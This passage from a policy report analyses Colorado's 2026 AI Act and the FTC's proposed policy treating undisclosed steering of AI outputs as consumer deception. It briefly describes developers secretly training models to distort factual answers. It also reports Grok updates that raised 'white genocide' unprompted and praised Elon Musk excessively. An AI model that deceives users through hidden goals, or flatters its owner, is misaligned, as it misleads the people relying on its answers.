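- **Correction and review.** The person can have wrong personal data corrected and can ask for human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and may not simply default to the system's output.

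The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected applicant could correct a record that omits a year of work experience but could not demand a higher estimate of future performance. These duties do not require a company to change a score because of its effect on a group.

The law also addresses xAI's complaint about breadth. It excludes tools used only to organize or summarize information for human review, which would probably cover the clerkship spreadsheet. It also excludes chatbots not marketed or intended for consequential decisions, if their usage policy forbids such use. The consumer version of Grok would probably qualify for this exclusion.

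Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, though he can deny that chance to knowing or repeat violators. The right to this 60-day period expires in 2030.

The 2026 Act leaves discrimination itself to laws that Colorado already had. If a decision influenced by an automated system breaks one of those laws, a court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. For example, if an employer illegally rejects applicants with the help of a program sold for ranking résumés, the vendor may share the fault. If the employer had instead repurposed a customer-service tool to rank them, the vendor would not be liable under this provision.

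The law also voids contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

### Why Colorado repealed the law

Rodriguez was the only sponsor reported to have connected the weaker bill to federal policy. At a committee hearing on May 5, he said the new bill was "not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that". Colorado Newsline reported that he described the bill as a response to the fact that Trump's administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". He complained mainly about the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy.

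The sponsors also said that repeal would make the lawsuit moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026), but they did not give this as their reason for repeal. Coleman called the bill the product of "years of work" in a statement from the Colorado Senate Democrats. Representative Monica Duran, a House sponsor, credited the working group, according to the Colorado House Democrats. When Polis endorsed the draft in March, before xAI sued, he spoke of protecting consumers and supporting innovation.

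Business groups praised the compromise. According to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026), Furman told legislators it showed what could happen "when you put the right people in the room", and the Colorado Technology Association called the bill "meaningful progress". Consumer and labor groups were more guarded. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the working group, said all sides had made concessions. PYMNTS reported that Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, was "cautiously optimistic". None of them named the lawsuit as a reason for the deal.

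Rodriguez had privately tried to restore the impact assessments but gave up because venture capitalists and startups objected and the deal might have collapsed, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at a New York University center for business and human rights, called dropping the assessments "the wrong choice" because they can catch bias before it harms anyone. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said Colorado was going from a walk back to a crawl but was "still moving forward".

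The lawsuit cannot be why Colorado dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, because the working group had removed it from its draft 23 days before xAI sued. Colorado Newsline found the bill "virtually identical" to that draft except for a tighter limit on the time to cure violations. The suit may have made some legislators more willing to vote for repeal, but no sponsor said so. The enforcement pause reduced the pressure for repeal, since companies no longer had to fear enforcement from June 30 if the bill failed.

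The December order is harder to rule out as an influence, because the working group did much of its bargaining after Trump signed it and some members wanted to protect the state's broadband money. But Rodriguez had already proposed in August 2025 to replace the whole 2024 Act, including its ban on algorithmic discrimination. At most, the order added to the pressure on Colorado to accept a weaker law.

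## Federal pressure after the repeal, May to December 2026

Seven weeks after Colorado repealed the 2024 Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy that treated the replacement law as a possible cause of consumer deception. Trump's December 2025 order had given the FTC's chairman until March to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The chairman missed that deadline by almost four months. Kevin Moriarty, who advised the previous chair, Lina Khan, noted in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that some observers had assumed the administration dropped the plan because Colorado had repealed its law.

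The FTC published the proposal on July 1 under the title *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The vote was 2–0, and the commission no longer had any members from the opposing party. The commissioners explained how they would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, but proposed no new rule. They gave the public until July 31 to comment.

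### From advertising to preemption

Under the commission's long-standing test, a company deceives people if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that affects the consumer's choices. The commission applied that test to AI in four steps:

1. AI companies advertise their systems as accurate. The commission quoted Anthropic's description of its Claude model as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It took such advertising as a promise, partly implied, that a system aims for the best output its technology and resources allow.
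2. Users believe the promise. They ask AI systems about their health, money and relationships, and the commission cited a figure that they accept the answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal breaks the promise and so deceives its users. The commission's example was a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The motive is irrelevant, even if the company is trying to obey a state law.
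4. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, so federal law overrides it to the extent of the conflict.

The commission's earlier AI cases mostly concerned specific claims about what a product could do. For instance, it had acted against DoNotPay for claiming its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The new theory concerns the goals a developer designs a system to meet.

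It does not cover unintended errors. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the company has not deceived anyone, unless it misrepresented how often that happens.

A company could also avoid liability by telling users about its other goals. The commission's example, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, is a clear notice that the system puts some goals ahead of what its users ask for or expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from users' expectations. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says it is unclear whether a company would satisfy the commission by stating that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

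The commission's theory fits one version of the earlier hiring example well. A software vendor that secretly added ten points to every score in group B, while advertising its scores as honest estimates, would be deceiving the employers who bought them. But the theory might also cover a vendor that picked, from two equally accurate models, the one with the smaller gap between groups. That vendor would have pursued a goal its customers had not asked for, but its choice would not have made the scores less accurate.

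The evidence for the first three steps is thin. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, reviewed it in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The 90% figure came from a Forbes column about Anthropic's users. Sayyed wrote that the figure may show that people rely on AI, but not what they expect developers to train it for. He classed much of the quoted advertising as puffery, boasts that the commission itself says ordinary consumers do not take seriously. To support the idea that companies secretly distort facts, the commission relied mainly on one Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

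The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that favors light regulation, raised a weaker objection. ICLE pointed out that AI companies warn users about errors, and quoted OpenAI as saying that "accuracy will never reach 100%". But users cannot tell from a warning about mistakes that a system's developer had another goal. The commission had already acknowledged that companies promise only to strive for accuracy.

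The commission's own 1984 decision in *International Harvester* is a bigger problem. Moriarty wrote that the commission refused in that case to treat a company's mere silence about a product hazard as deceptive, because doing so would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". To get around that precedent, the commission now has to find an implied promise in the advertising of a whole industry.

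### Which Colorado law the commission meant

News reports disagreed about which Colorado law was the target. A Stateline article, which Denver's Westword published as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described it as the ban on algorithmic discrimination that Colorado had already repealed. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) identified it as the 2026 Act.

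PPC Land was right, because the commission named "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" in its summary. The commission acknowledged in a footnote that the state had "materially revised" the law but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The confusion is understandable, because the commission also described the duties in the 2024 Act. The FTC (2026) referred only to "Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act" in its press release and said the law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

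The 2026 Act imposes no duty to prevent discrimination, so any such pressure must come from elsewhere. Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington's blog, traced the commission's concern to the section that divides fault between developers and deployers when an AI-influenced decision violates an existing discrimination law.

Suppose a vendor sells a program for ranking résumés. If a court rules that an employer's use of the program had an unlawful disparate impact, the vendor may bear part of the liability. The vendor can't know in advance which customers could show that their hiring criteria were a business necessity, so it might narrow the gaps between groups for all of them without disclosing it.

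That incentive is plausible, but it comes mainly from discrimination laws that Colorado had before it regulated AI, not from the 2026 Act. The vendor's liability depends on those older laws. If fear of such liability is enough to create a conflict with Section 5, so is any state discrimination law that can apply to a software vendor. The commission says motive is irrelevant, so a vendor that secretly changed its rankings to help customers comply with federal employment law would be deceiving them in the same way.

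The Act also makes secrecy harder because it requires developers to document their systems for deployers. Most of the commission's examples, such as answers to factual questions and relationship advice, involve general chatbots, which the Act largely excludes.

### Whether a company can obey both laws

The privacy group EPIC rejected the commission's theory in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). It argued that companies must follow state AI laws and that doing so cannot violate Section 5. It added that a company that ignored those laws would be more likely to deceive consumers.

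EPIC overstated its case, because a company that altered its scores to satisfy a state and advertised them as unaltered would mislead its customers, whatever its reason. Even other opponents of the proposal accept that obeying state law is no defense to deception.

But the deception in that case is in the advertising, and no one has identified a Colorado provision that requires false advertising. Sayyed argued that a company can change its system to meet Colorado's requirements and tell users it has done so, which is the remedy the commission itself proposed. Although ICLE wants a single national AI policy rather than a patchwork of state rules, it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act.

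The commission could reply that Colorado's law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts sometimes find that federal law preempts a state law for that reason, even when a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggested that the commission might argue that Colorado makes secret steering more likely by pressing developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully.

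The only case the commission cited on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), does little to support that argument. The Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities, because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over that industry's interstate rates and facilities. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and gives the FTC no comparable control over the design of AI.

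Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general, according to Moriarty. That may explain why the commission's proposal said that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, but did not say that Colorado's law conflicts. The commission also quoted the White House, which in a fact sheet on the December order accused states such as California and Colorado of considering laws that would "insert left-wing ideology" into AI systems. ICLE complained that the commission repeated the charge without analyzing either state's laws. Stateline asked the FTC whether officials believed any state or city law was violating federal law, and got no answer.

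### What a policy statement can do

Even if the commission were right about the conflict, it could not override a state law by publishing its opinion. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made this point in a letter in March, four months before the proposal came out, writing that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law" (TechFreedom, 2026).

The fullest version of this objection is in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), filed by the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF. The filing compares the proposal to a policy statement on internet freedom that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2005. Three years later, the agency tried to enforce the statement's principles against Comcast, which had interfered with file-sharing programs. A federal appeals court threw out the agency's order in 2010 because it had no adequate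 basis in a statute. Public Knowledge had helped file the complaint against Comcast.

The groups also found support in the December order. Trump asked for the FTC statement in one section and, in the next, for a bill in Congress that would preempt state AI laws. He would hardly have needed the bill if the FTC statement could preempt those laws.

The critics disagree about whether the FTC could create a binding national obligation on its own. Sayyed thought the commission would have to use its formal rulemaking procedure, with hearings and a developed record. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argued that even a formal rule would fail, because Congress never gave the commission power to set accuracy standards for AI outputs or to preempt state AI laws.

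The commission can still sue a company and test its theory in court, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that eventually wins. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who filed his own comment, told Stateline that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Tyler Thompson, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Denver, expected the federal campaign to push states toward narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's safety.

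### The commission as a judge of truth

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the commission to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argued that this would be plainly unconstitutional, and that AI developers' choices about training deserve the same protection as newspapers' editing. They also doubted that this administration could judge accuracy fairly, since the White House still maintains that the 2020 election was stolen.

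Moriarty read the proposal more narrowly, expecting the commission to police companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. On that reading, a developer could make its chatbot as progressive as it liked, provided it did not promise otherwise. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expected the commission to defend itself in much the same way, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

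That defense works for a specific promise. If a company advertises that its system ranks applicants only on their skills, the commission can check whether it does. The defense works less well for an implied promise to give the "best" output, because proving that a company broke it requires deciding what the best output would have been. Sayyed observed that a factual question may have an accurate answer, but a request for marriage advice has many defensible ones. He urged the commission to limit its theory to claims it could verify.

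He also objected that the commission's examples were one-sided. It treated an undisclosed aim of "equity" as a likely deception but exempted limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, although these can also prevent users from getting what they asked for. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF expected the same bias in enforcement. They pointed to one update after which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and another after which it praised Elon Musk excessively. The FTC had not acted against xAI over either update.

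The free-speech objection is awkward for the administration because the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, though on other grounds. In that suit, xAI argued that its choices in training Grok are protected speech. If xAI is right, the First Amendment limits the FTC as well as Colorado.

Some groups that share the administration's dislike of state AI laws opposed the proposal for this reason. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer agreed that a patchwork of state rules threatens interstate commerce but warned against "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government.

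The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, was more supportive. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) called the proposal "an important step" and asked the commission to extend it to answers that rely heavily on Chinese, Russian or Iranian state media. It did not mention Colorado or preemption. FDD supported the disclosure part of the proposal, which would matter just as much without any state AI laws.

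The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on August 31, a month after comments closed.

### Congress, and Colorado's next deadline

Congress could settle who has authority by passing a preemption law, but it had twice refused to block state AI laws in 2025. The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium from the budget bill in July. Republicans then tried to attach a similar measure to a defense bill but dropped it in December. Members of both parties objected, and EPIC cited a letter from 17 Republican governors opposing the first attempt.

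The White House tried again on March 20, 2026, with its legislative framework for a national AI law. The framework calls for Americans to have a remedy when federal agencies try to dictate what AI platforms tell them, which fits poorly with the FTC's later proposal. At the end of July, Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

The Colorado attorney general's office issued draft rules in August and October, with a hearing on October 26. The rules affect companies preparing for the 2026 Act and also the xAI case. xAI's deadline for requesting a preliminary injunction depends on when the state adopts final rules, and the court's April pause on enforcement depends on the ruling on that request.

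While that order stands, the 2026 Act could take effect on January 1, 2027, with nobody able to enforce it. Weiser could not act on a violation committed that day unless the court had ruled by mid-December. Companies would still have to comply, and could face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation once the protection ends.
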